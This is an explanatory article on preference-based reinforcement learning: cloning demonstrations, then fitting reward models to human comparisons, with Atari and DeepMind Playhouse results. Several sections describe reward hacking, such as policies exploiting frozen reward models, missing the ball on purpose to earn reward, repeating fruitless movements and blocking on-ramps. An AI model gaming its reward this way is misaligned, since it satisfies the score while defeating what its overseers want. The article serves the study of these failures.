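# Preference-based reinforcement learning in robotics and games: cloning demonstrations, then learning from human rankings of the policy's own attempts

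## How the two-stage method works

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot or a game character from people's judgements about which of two attempts was better. People watch pairs of recordings and pick the better one, and a model fitted to their choices computes a number, the reward, for the program's behaviour. The program then shifts towards actions that earn more reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer has to write the rule that computes the reward. In the two-stage method, the robot first learns to copy demonstrations of the task, then improves using people's comparisons of its own attempts. Developers train language models such as ChatGPT in the same sequence, as Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) note in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

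People can easily see whether a robot arm has put a cup down gently, but it is harder to write a reward for doing so. If the reward penalises speed at the moment of contact, the arm can score perfectly by hovering above the table for ever. If it penalises force at the wrist, the arm can drop the cup from a centimetre up, when the wrist registers nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as similar tasks, where a simple hand-written reward tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what people wanted.

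### Copying the demonstrations

A policy maps what the arm observes (camera images, joint angles) to the action it takes (a motor command). Most policies assign probabilities to actions, and π(a | o) is the probability of action a after observation o. Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions up to the last step, T. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person or other expert produced by doing the task, for instance by steering the arm with a joystick.

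Behavioural cloning is supervised learning on these recordings, with the observation as input and the demonstrator's action as the right answer. Training adjusts the policy to make this sum small:

cloning loss = − Σ log π(a | o), over every observation and action in the demonstrations

This loss is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations. A step adds 0.11 to the loss if the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. For continuous commands, such as motor speeds, the loss uses a probability density instead of a probability. If that density is a bell curve of fixed width, minimizing the loss is equivalent to minimizing the squared distance between the policy's command and the demonstrator's.

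The weakness of cloning is that demonstrations show only the situations the demonstrator got into. Suppose the clone brings the cup in two centimetres too far to the left. No demonstration contains quite that view of the table, so the next action is partly a guess. That guess moves the arm even further from the situations in the demonstrations, and the cup ends up on its side. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic worst case. A clone that errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visited can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps once it runs on its own, because there are T chances to slip and one slip can spoil up to T later steps. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, the worst case is 10 errors per attempt, compared with 0.1 if errors did not lead to further errors.

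Researchers dispute how often real clones come near that bound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning with the log loss above does better than the old analysis implied. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and a single network serves all time steps and can represent the expert, the shortfall grows only in proportion to T, even when every step carries reward. The quadratic growth can return if the expert's actions vary at random, and people's movements do vary when they repeat a task such as setting down a cup.

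Continuous actions make things worse, at least in theory. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable physical system that tends to damp disturbances. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the milder guarantees are ill-suited to continuous control because they require a statistical match to the expert that a clone cannot achieve there, since a clone that is slightly off at every step never takes exactly the expert's action. Yet Foster and colleagues also cloned a simulated two-legged walker, which has continuous actions, and found that errors did not grow with the length of the walk. Their demonstrator was another program, trained by reinforcement learning, and was probably steadier than a person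 with a joystick. Whether errors grow exponentially depends partly on the data. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* also finds that demonstrations with good coverage, meaning that they contain the situations the policy will need, avoid the compounding even in unstable systems.

Even without compounding errors, cloning reproduces the demonstrators' faults, because the loss is lowest when the policy does what they did. If three demonstrators in ten bang the cup down, the best possible clone bangs it down about three times in ten, because nothing in the recordings marks those three as worse. More data of the same kind only makes the clone reproduce the fault more exactly. In their theoretical analysis, Foster and colleagues likewise measure the clone against the expert and do not assume that the expert is any good.

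### Collecting comparisons

The second stage starts from the clone, which is called the reference policy in this role. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives the whole procedure as a protocol, condensed below.

1. Clone the demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record its attempts, or rollouts.
3. Cut short segments out of the rollouts, show them to a judge in pairs, and store which one the judge preferred.
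4. Fit a reward model, a network that gives behaviour a numerical score, to the stored preferences.
5. Run reinforcement learning on that score for a while, then return to step 2 with the changed policy.

In their version, a segment lasts 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds. The judge sees two segments and can prefer either one, call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair is discarded. In most of their experiments, the judge was a program that could read the game's true score and picked the segment with the higher one. These synthetic preferences are easy to collect and let researchers check what the reward model has learned, but they don't include the mistakes people make when they get bored or misread a clip.

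The judge compares segments instead of scoring them because, as Christiano and colleagues found, people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On simulated robots, where a program did the judging, a model fitted to comparisons also worked much better than one fitted to the true total rewards, probably because the totals varied so widely in scale. The judge sees segments instead of single actions because people can follow a second or two of movement. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out that, for a machine with many joints and a body unlike ours, a person can hardly tell whether one motor command in one posture was good.

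### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model gives each step a score r(o, a), and the score R of a segment is the sum over its steps. To connect scores with choices, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring segment A to segment B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

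Chess ratings work on the same principle, where the gap between two players' ratings determines the chance that one beats the other. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice.

Suppose the model scores a soft landing, A, at 2.0 and a harder one, B, at 1.0. Then exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. If the judge does prefer A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the judge prefers B, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the score of B and lowers that of A. If the judge calls the two equal, the loss is the average of those two values, 0.81, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the scores are equal.

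The formula uses only the difference between the summed scores. Adding 0.1 to the score of every step raises both 25-step sums by 2.5, to 4.5 and 3.5, so the difference is still 1.0 and the prediction is still 0.73. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the score scale, which matters later in training. When the lengths differ, the same addition does change the prediction. If B had 30 steps, its sum would rise to 4.0, and the prediction would drop to 0.62.

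The lack of a fixed zero would be harmless if every attempt lasted equally long. When the arm can end its attempt early, adding an arbitrary positive constant to the rewards encourages it to prolong the attempt, and adding a negative one encourages it to stop. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the learned rewards to zero mean and a constant spread. They also removed early endings from their tasks, because the moment an episode ends reveals information about the goal. Doubling all the scores, unlike shifting them, does change the predictions (a gap of 2.0 gives a probability of 0.88). But the size of the scores then reflects how consistently judges choose between similar clips, which is not the information needed for reinforcement learning. Ibarz and colleagues treat the scale as arbitrary and reset it every 100,000 steps.

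Judges also make mistakes, and under the plain formula a single mistake can distort the fit. If the model scores A ten points above B and a judge clicks on B by accident, the loss on that label is about 10. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either answer then never falls below 0.05, so the loss on a mistaken label never exceeds 3.0.

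### Improving the policy while holding it near the clone

Once the reward model is in place, training works much like ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy runs, the reward model's scores are added up, and an optimiser makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. But the reward model was trained only on segments from past rollouts, so its scores for unfamiliar behaviour are extrapolations. In searching for high scores, the optimiser will find behaviour that the model scores too highly. The result is reward hacking, in which the score rises for behaviour that the judges would not approve.

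One remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy, written π₀. The usual charge is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which at one observation is

KL = Σ π(a | o) log( π(a | o) / π₀(a | o) ), over all actions a

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours actions that the old one seldom took. Training maximises the expected value, over rollouts of the new policy, of

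Σ [ r(o, a) − β · KL ], over the steps of the rollout

where β sets the price of departure.

The trade-off is visible in a single decision, where the arm can lower the cup slowly, for a score of 1, or fast, for a score of 0. In this one-step case, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a) · exp(r(a) / β). If the reference policy goes slowly half the time, β = 1 raises that to 73%, and β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%. If it goes slowly only once in a hundred attempts, β = 1 raises that to only 2.7%, while β = 0.1 still reaches 99.6%. If it never goes slowly, the penalty for doing so is infinite at every β, so a gap in the demonstrations remains after the second stage. Even a behaviour that appears once in ten thousand rollouts is hard to learn in practice, because the policy has to produce it before training can reward it.

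Other methods also keep the policy close to the demonstrations or the clone. Ibarz and colleagues kept part of the cloning loss throughout the second stage. This loss applied only to the demonstration data and pushed the estimated value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin. Macuglia and colleagues search only among policies whose trajectory distributions are within a certain Hellinger distance of the clone's. This limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, so the policy must stay closer to a clone trained on more data. Some methods skip the reward model and change the policy's action probabilities directly from the preference labels (direct preference fitting).

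The second protection is to keep collecting fresh comparisons during training, which is why the protocol loops. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start, their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the rallies went on without end. The early comparisons included too few of the situations a better player would meet. Careless judging cannot have been the cause, because a program with access to the true score supplied the labels.

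### What each stage supplies

Comparisons carry very little information, at most one bit each. The contractors who judged for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison, which allows roughly 700 to 1,200 bits an hour without a pause. Ibarz and colleagues estimate a few hundred bits an hour in practice. A demonstration, by contrast, gives an action for every step.

Comparisons are also useless when neither attempt is better than the other. A robot arm that starts with random motion will wave about without touching the cup, and a judge who sees two clips of this has no reason to prefer either. After cloning, the arm can reach the table with the cup in its grip, and the clips then differ in ways that people care about.

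Comparisons cover the policy's own rollouts, including off-centre approaches and awkward grips that demonstrators never got into. They also let evaluators rank a landing above anything in the demonstrations, so the demonstrator's skill no longer limits the policy. Macuglia and colleagues prove that more demonstrations make the preference stage more efficient, but they assume the demonstrator's policy is the best available, so their analysis leaves no room for the second stage to improve on it.

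### Rankings, corrections and success labels

People can give feedback on a rollout in other ways, and several robot projects combine them. With corrections, an expert looks at the situations the policy reached and supplies the right action for each. The DAgger algorithm, from Ross and colleagues, runs the policy, has the expert label every situation the policy visited, adds the labels to the data and clones again. The total error then grows as uTε instead of T²ε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to that total if the expert takes over afterwards. u is small when a cup is two centimetres off course but larger when the cup is dropped, which shrinks the advantage. DAgger needs an expert who can do the task and who stays available throughout training, whereas a person who ranks only has to recognise the better result.

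A success label records whether a single rollout achieved the goal, while a ranking compares rollouts with each other. Two attempts that both leave the cup upright get the same success label even if one was louder, whereas a ranking distinguishes them. But if both attempts break the cup, a judge ranking them will still prefer one, and the ranking does not record that both failed.

Rankings can cover more than two items. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) measured how fast a learner approached a known reward function in a driving simulation and a lunar-landing game. The learner learned as much per query from a full ranking of three options as from a choice of the best of five.

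### Learning from preferences before the combined method

Research on preferences began with tasks that nobody could demonstrate. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarms of small robots, where the goal is set for the whole swarm and a person cannot demonstrate what each robot should do. The robot shows a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, a simple linear model learns to predict the ranking, and the robot searches for a policy that the model rates highly. In a simulated maze, the robot had to show 39 policies on average to reach the target, compared with 140 when the search used the rankings directly without a model. A fixed rule based on distance to the target and time of arrival replaced the expert. The paper describes random first policies as uninteresting and hard to rank, so it starts with two chosen for their varied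 sensor readings, though this choice made little difference after the first few steps.

The follow-up paper, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), chose each new policy by how useful the expert's answer was likely to be. On two small simulated problems, driving a car up a hill and scheduling drug doses, it needed about 15 comparisons to match a rival method that started with an expert's trajectory. A program again did the ranking.

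Whole attempts take a long time to watch, so Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012) uses snippets, usually ten steps long. Both snippets in a pair start from the same state. This makes the comparison fair, but it requires a simulator that can jump to any chosen state, which is impossible with real objects such as a cup in mid-air. The paper models the judge's errors with a bell curve, whereas later work uses the logistic model. Its judge was an automated expert that compared each snippet with the behaviour of a hand-designed target policy.

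Christiano and colleagues dropped the requirement for a common starting state, used deep networks, and had people compare the attempts. Contractors did most of the judging after reading a task description of one or two sentences. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 labels nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward, and human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. Human labels outperformed synthetic ones on a simulated four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions told people to favour an upright stance. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no readily available reward function, from 900 comparisons that the researchers themselves judged in less than an hour.

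Training went less smoothly on seven Atari games. With 5,500 human labels, the program still could not finish the first level of Q\*bert, where short clips are confusing to watch. In the driving game Enduro, random play rarely overtakes another car, so a program that judged play by the true score had little to reward, and learning was slow. Human judges improved learning by giving credit for getting closer to the car in front, which random driving sometimes did.

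## Atari: demonstrations and comparisons combined

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues, a team from DeepMind and OpenAI, gave the two-stage method its first full test with deep networks. They used nine Atari games because each game keeps its own score, which they could hide from the policy during training and use afterwards to measure how well the policy played. Christiano and colleagues had already tried six of the games with comparisons alone. The other three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) are hard to explore, meaning that a beginner seldom stumbles on actions that earn points. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017), a strong algorithm with access to the score but no demonstrations averaged 0.1 points in Montezuma's Revenge, while a human player scored over 32,000 in every demonstration.

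### The policy and its margin loss

Ibarz and colleagues took their learning algorithm, DQfD, from that 2017 paper. A network receives the last four screens as its observation o and outputs a value Q(o, a) for each of 18 joystick actions a. This value estimates the total future reward after taking action a, with later rewards counting for less. The policy picks the action with the highest value, except when it occasionally picks one at random.

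Ordinary Q-learning adjusts the values until they are consistent: the value of an action should equal the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the best action after that. On demonstrations alone, this goes wrong. The demonstrator never tried most of the actions in most situations, so nothing ties their values to real outcomes. The update rule then picks out the highest of these arbitrary values and spreads it back to earlier steps. Hester and colleagues prevent this with an extra term:

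margin loss = max over a of [ Q(o, a) + m(a) ] − Q(o, a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and m(a) is zero for that action and a fixed margin for all others. Ibarz and colleagues set the margin to 1. Suppose the demonstrator jumped, and the network assigns a value of 2.0 to jumping and 1.6 to standing still. The bracket comes to 2.0 for jumping and 2.6 for standing still, so the loss is 0.6. Training pushes the values apart until jumping's value is higher by 1, which brings the loss to zero. This term replaces the log loss used in ordinary cloning because the network outputs values instead of probabilities.

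The method keeps the demonstrations in the training data permanently instead of using a KL penalty. The margin loss therefore continues to pull the policy towards the demonstrator's play, even if the demonstrator played badly.

### Training in order

An expert game tester supplied the demonstrations, playing three to nine games of each title. The policy first trained on 20,000 batches drawn from them. The reward model was still untrained and gave small random rewards, so the Q-learning part of the loss added mostly noise.

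The clone then played, and the software cut 500 pairs of clips from its games for the judge to compare. In some runs, a program also paired each of those 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as better. This tripled the initial data to 1,500 comparisons without taking more of the judge's time.

Next, the reward model trained on the labels for 50,000 batches. Its input was the same four screens the policy received, with the score blacked out. The action was left out because including it had brought no improvement. The policy then pretrained on the demonstrations again, this time for 60,000 batches. Q-learning needs a reward for every demonstrated step, and no useful reward model could be trained until the first clone had played and a judge had compared its clips. The second round therefore gave the policy values based on learned rewards before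 it began learning from its own play.

The main loop ran for 500 iterations of 100,000 steps, or 50 million in all, which is about 39 days of play at 15 steps per second. After each iteration, the reward model trained for 6,250 batches on all the labels collected so far. New labels came in quickly at first and more slowly later. The software picked clips at random. Christiano and colleagues had favoured clips on which several reward models disagreed, but Ibarz and colleagues found that this did no better than random choice and slowed the updates.

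The researchers also hid lost lives and game endings from the policy, so it experienced one unbroken session. In every game except Pong, the program that judged the comparisons penalized the end of a game, and the policy had to learn about this penalty from the comparisons. This arrangement later caused problems in Seaquest.

### Labels, judges and hours

The full schedule had 6,800 labels, and the reduced ones had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Most runs used synthetic preferences. In a smaller set of runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning judged either 6,800 or 3,400 comparisons. These runs used demonstrations but no automatic labels.

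Ibarz and colleagues estimate that people can provide 750 labels per hour, so the full schedule takes about nine hours. The demonstrations took less time, from about 12 minutes of play for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert. They compared four setups: imitation alone, comparisons alone, demonstrations with comparisons, and demonstrations with comparisons and automatic labels.

### Results by game

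The table gives average scores. The combined method here used the full schedule of synthetic preferences plus automatic labels. The imitation scores and those in the last column, where DQfD trained on the game's real score, come from Hester and colleagues, who used the same demonstrations.

| Game | Tester | Imitation alone | Combined method | DQfD with true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 366 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
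| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | −20.4 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 500 | 12,400 |

Imitation alone performed poorly in almost every game, leaving plenty of room to improve. Ibarz and colleagues report that combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation in eight of nine games, all except Private Eye. With only about 1,000 comparisons, or roughly an hour and a half of judging, the combination beat imitation in seven. In six games, the gain held in every condition they tried.

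Private Eye was different partly because the clone was already good. Even DQfD trained on the true score did slightly worse than imitation. But synthetic preferences without automatic labels lowered the score much further. Points are rare in this game, so most pairs of clips contain none and the judge calls them equal. Some actions are worth 10 points and others 25,000, but a comparison doesn't record how much better one clip is. A clip worth 10 gets the same label against one worth 11 as against one worth 100. The reward model probably learned too little from such labels to keep the policy on the tester's route. Automatic labels, which mark the tester's play as good, raised the score to about 52,000, so Private Eye is an exception only without them.

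Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons people labeled, and more feedback did not improve its performance in Hero either. In Q\*bert, demonstrations plus about 1,100 labels beat 6,800 labels without demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, helped considerably, and half worked about as well as the full set. Across all the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

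The combined method still reached less than a tenth of the tester's score in Montezuma's Revenge. The copying was also brittle. The software accidentally blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations and in the policy's own screens, and this cut the policy's scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations.

Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, a driving game. The tester averaged 641 and never scored above 803. Comparisons alone brought the policy to about 1,600, compared with 1,200 for the combined method in the table. The margin loss kept the policy close to the tester's mediocre driving, and extra labels helped only when there were no demonstrations. When Ibarz and colleagues phased out the margin loss during training, results improved in Enduro but got worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The method included no way to determine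 which games needed demonstrations. Two referees for NeurIPS 2018, where the paper appeared, had questioned keeping imperfect demonstrations in the data permanently.

Automatic labels have a similar weakness. In Breakout, a strong player knocks a tunnel through the wall of bricks and lets the ball bounce behind it. The tester never did this, yet every automatic label ranked the tester's clip above the policy's, and performance suffered.

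The policy performed poorly on Seaquest, a submarine game, in every setup because it never learned to surface. A submarine that stays down loses the game but gets more time to shoot at enemies, and the points from shooting outweighed the small penalty at the end. The comparisons also did not capture how much more it is worth to collect all the divers and surface with them.

The paper claims superhuman play in Pong and Enduro, but this tester was easy to beat in both games, losing at Pong on average and scoring no higher than 0 in Enduro.

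One NeurIPS referee raised a more basic objection. If the labels come from a program that can read the score, the reward model may simply be recovering that score, so the fair comparison is with DQfD trained on the score directly. The combined method does worse than DQfD in seven of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues reply that the comparison is unequal, because the labelled clips covered at most 340,000 steps, under 1% of the policy's experience, whereas DQfD saw the score at every step. That is a reasonable defence of the method's efficiency, but it doesn't address the worry that human judges may be worse than the program.

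The same referee asked whether the judges' hours would have been better spent on extra demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues did not test this directly, but half the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them, so extra ones would probably have added little once comparisons were available.

### Exploiting a frozen reward model

To examine the reward model separately from the policy, the team froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game than one trained alongside its reward model, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier because its scores are sensible from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy did much worse. The reward model's score kept climbing while the game score collapsed, a clear case of reward hacking. Careless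 judging was not the cause, since the reward models were trained on synthetic labels.

Timing was part of the problem. In most games, learned and true rewards matched well when added up over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25. If the reward model gives reward when the character comes near a key, a moment before picking it up, a policy could step towards the key and back indefinitely, collecting reward without ever taking the key.

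When labelling continues during training, the judge has a chance to catch reward hacking, in which the policy uses a trick to earn a high learned reward without doing what the judge wants. Once the policy repeats the trick often enough, the judge sees it in randomly sampled clips and prefers something else, and the next update lowers the reward for it. Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score drop temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but they found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen.

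In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) also recommended continued feedback but were less sure that it would be enough. They wrote that uncertainty about whether such loopholes can be closed in practice may be the greatest weakness of learned rewards. Labelling also corrects a loophole only after the agent has exploited it. An Atari game restarts after a bad attempt, but Leike and colleagues point out that a physical robot could break its own hardware or injure someone.

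The frozen-model test took up about half a page of the Atari paper. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, followed it up with a simulated running robot and synthetic preferences. They trained the original policy for between 1 million and 8 million steps, keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they repeated reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each frozen reward model. When the original policy trained longer, it ran better, but the new policies ran worse.

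Their explanation is that a well-trained policy fills the label set with good running, so the reward model is trained on few clips of the stage between stumbling and running, where a new policy has to begin. In a second experiment, the policy was supposed to stay in one of two rooms. Single reward networks wrongly gave high scores to some places in the other room, which the policy seldom visited. Averaging five networks shrank these errors, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. McKinney and colleagues did not find the same effect of longer training in their small grid worlds, and they caution that the Atari failures may have another cause. Still, good play by the original policy is weak evidence that its reward model is correct, and the model could fail if a developer reuses it to train a new robot.

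Random sampling is also a slow way to find loopholes, because many of the clips show nothing wrong. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) search for loopholes deliberately. They start from a hand-written reward, such as average traffic speed, which a policy can raise by blocking the on-ramps to a motorway. They train a policy on that reward and collect comparisons between its rollouts and those of a reference policy, which need not be very good. A network then uses these comparisons to learn a correction to add to the reward.

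The training loss keeps the correction near zero wherever the original reward agreed with the judge. Where they disagreed, the loss favours lowering the reward of the rejected rollout over raising that of the preferred one, because most loopholes come from rewards that are too high. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, again with synthetic preferences, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The Atari team had also used automatic labels to compare the policy's play with a trusted alternative, but only at the start, and they assumed that the alternative was always better.

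### When contractors did the judging

The contractors' labels worked about as well as synthetic ones in most games and better in Beamrider, probably because people gave some credit for promising play before it earned points. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, their labels were clearly worse.

In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The learned reward reflected this preference, so the policy could sometimes get more reward by deliberately missing the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game deducts no points for losing a life. The policy became passive, since staying put is the surest way not to die.

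The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but their labels show that they also preferred clips in which the character seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This preference created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the policy repeated some fruitless movement because the movement itself earned reward. It had this effect even though one might expect it to help in games where points are hard to find.

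An experiment by MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, suggests why this happens. Online workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing forbidden cells, scoring each step from −50 to 50. The dog's moves were scripted, and on the third walk every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. Workers whose dog had previously walked straight through the forbidden cells gave the first step of this detour 9.8 on average, while those whose dog had taken the detour all along gave it −18.3. People were judging improvement, so their opinion of a given action changed with the dog's behaviour.

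A reward model whose only input is the screen cannot represent that change. When a contractor prefers a clip of the character heading for a door, they mean that this is progress for now. But the label stays in the data for the rest of training, so the movement can keep earning reward long after it stops being progress. The dog's trainers gave scores instead of comparisons, so the parallel isn't exact, but the same habit would produce the pits that Ibarz and colleagues saw.

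The contractors also labelled new clips less often than the program did, about every six hours, or once in roughly 12 iterations, while the program labelled after every iteration. A policy could therefore exploit a loophole in a contractor's reward model for over a million steps before anyone saw it. Each human experiment was run only once and each synthetic experiment three times, so small differences between the two kinds of judge mean little.

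Labeling mistakes also explain some of the gap. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that 5% to 10% of the contractors' labels were wrong. They reran the synthetic experiments with deliberate errors at various rates. Errors at the contractors' rate did little harm in most games but significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge, so mistakes were part of the problem there, along with the penalty for dying. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors' own idea of good play is the more likely cause.

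## DeepMind's simulated playroom: marking progress within one attempt

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) kept the two-stage method but asked people to mark good and bad moments within one attempt instead of choosing between two attempts. Sessions in a house full of toys are harder to compare than clips of Pong, which all show the same court and goal. A person makes up the tasks in the house, so two sessions may have almost nothing in common. Software added some artificial examples of failure to the human judgments.

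The Playhouse is a video-game house with a random layout of rooms, furniture and household objects. Two players share it. The setter gives instructions or asks questions by chat, and the solver walks around, handles objects and types replies. Some setters chose their tasks freely, while others worked from prompts such as "Ask the other player to hand you something." No hand-written reward could cover everything a setter might ask for.

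### The clone and its limits

The first stage comes from the team's previous paper, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). The clone learned from 275,676 five-minute episodes, almost three years of play, in which people played both roles. It received a small picture and the latest text 3.75 times a second, and each time it produced eight movement commands in a row and sometimes a few words. Besides imitating the episodes, it trained to tell whether a picture and an instruction came from the same recording. In live sessions, human setters judged it successful more than 70% of the time, about three quarters of the rate for human solvers.

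Policies that skip this stage move randomly and speak nonsense, according to Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), so people would have had little to judge without it.

But the cloning loss gives every moment the same weight. Players in the recordings were idle 69% of the time on average, so much of the loss came from predicting inaction. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) notes that a grasp may occur only once in a task, yet it counts no more than any idle step. A clone can therefore predict people's actions well and still fail at the one that matters. The loss was also a poor guide to when to stop training. People always rated the policy worse when training stopped at the lowest loss on unseen recordings than when it continued.

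### Why the team did not rank whole episodes

Suppose the setter in one episode asks the solver to make a row of yellow fruit and then name the colour of a lamp, while the setter in another asks for a tower of books. If the first solver gets the fruit right but the lamp wrong, and the second builds half the tower, a judge has no sensible way to say which episode went better. The Interactive Agents Team compares this to choosing between an apple and an orange.

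The team gives two reasons against solving this by starting both episodes from the same scene and having the setter ask for the same things. Resetting the scene is difficult outside a simulator, since someone has to put back everything the robot has moved. Long interactions also diverge even when they start identically, because the setter reacts to what the solver does.

The first reason is weak in the Playhouse, because software can rebuild any starting layout, as the team later did to train and test the policy. The second reason is stronger, but it applies to long exchanges. Two attempts at a single instruction, such as lifting a particular boat, would have been similar enough to compare. The case for giving up comparisons between attempts is therefore strongest for physical robots and open-ended conversation.

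### Marking one episode

Raters watched recorded episodes from the solver's point of view, using the mouse to move backwards and forwards. They placed a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or got closer to completing it, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf each earned a positive mark. Picking up something else, wandering into another room or knocking things over earned a negative one. For conversation, raters marked whether each of the solver's replies was correct and relevant.

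Raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode, and most episodes had only one rater. In some episodes, the clone was the solver. In others, both players were people, which gave the raters long stretches of good behaviour to mark. In still others, a second person watched the clone and took over when it failed, so the recording showed a mistake followed by its correction.

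### The inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model

The team turned these marks into comparisons between earlier and later points of the same episode. A positive mark means that the rater prefers the situation after it to the situation before it, and a negative mark means the reverse. The reward model is a network that computes a utility U from everything the solver has seen and heard up to a given time. Take two times t₁ and t₂, with t₂ the later, and call their utilities u₁ and u₂. The loss for the pair depends on the marks between them:

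- only positive marks: −log σ(u₂ − u₁)
- only negative marks: −log σ(u₁ − u₂)
- no marks: C · (u₂ − u₁)²
- marks of both kinds: no loss, because training skips the pair

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and C is the weight on the unmarked pairs. This version of the formula comes from the pseudocode in the paper's appendix. The version in the main text omits the unmarked pairs and, if read as a log-likelihood to be maximised, has the two times in the wrong order.

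Suppose the instruction is to put a duck on a shelf, and the episode lasts 30 seconds. The solver picks up the duck at 5 seconds, and the rater marks this as positive. The solver then stands still for a while and drops the duck on the floor at 25 seconds, which the rater marks as negative. Suppose also that the half-trained model gives a utility of 0 at the start, 1.5 at 10 seconds, 1.3 at 20 seconds and 0.4 at 30 seconds.

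| Times compared | Marks between them | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s and 10 s | positive | −log σ(1.5) = 0.20 |
| 0 s and 20 s | positive | −log σ(1.3) = 0.24 |
| 10 s and 20 s | none | C · 0.2² = 0.04C |
| 10 s and 30 s | negative | −log σ(1.1) = 0.29 |
| 20 s and 30 s | negative | −log σ(0.9) = 0.34 |
| 0 s and 30 s | both | skipped |

Training on this episode widens the gap in value between the empty-handed start and the moments when the solver holds the duck. It also increases the drop in value at the end and pulls the values at 10 and 20 seconds closer together. A single mark labels every pair of moments with one on each side of it, provided that no opposite mark falls between them, so a few clicks yield many comparisons. No term in the loss compares the start with the end, so the model can learn only from other episodes whether dropping the duck merely undoes the progress or leaves things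 worse than before.

The reward for each step is the change in utility:

r_t = U(x_{t+1}) − U(x_t)

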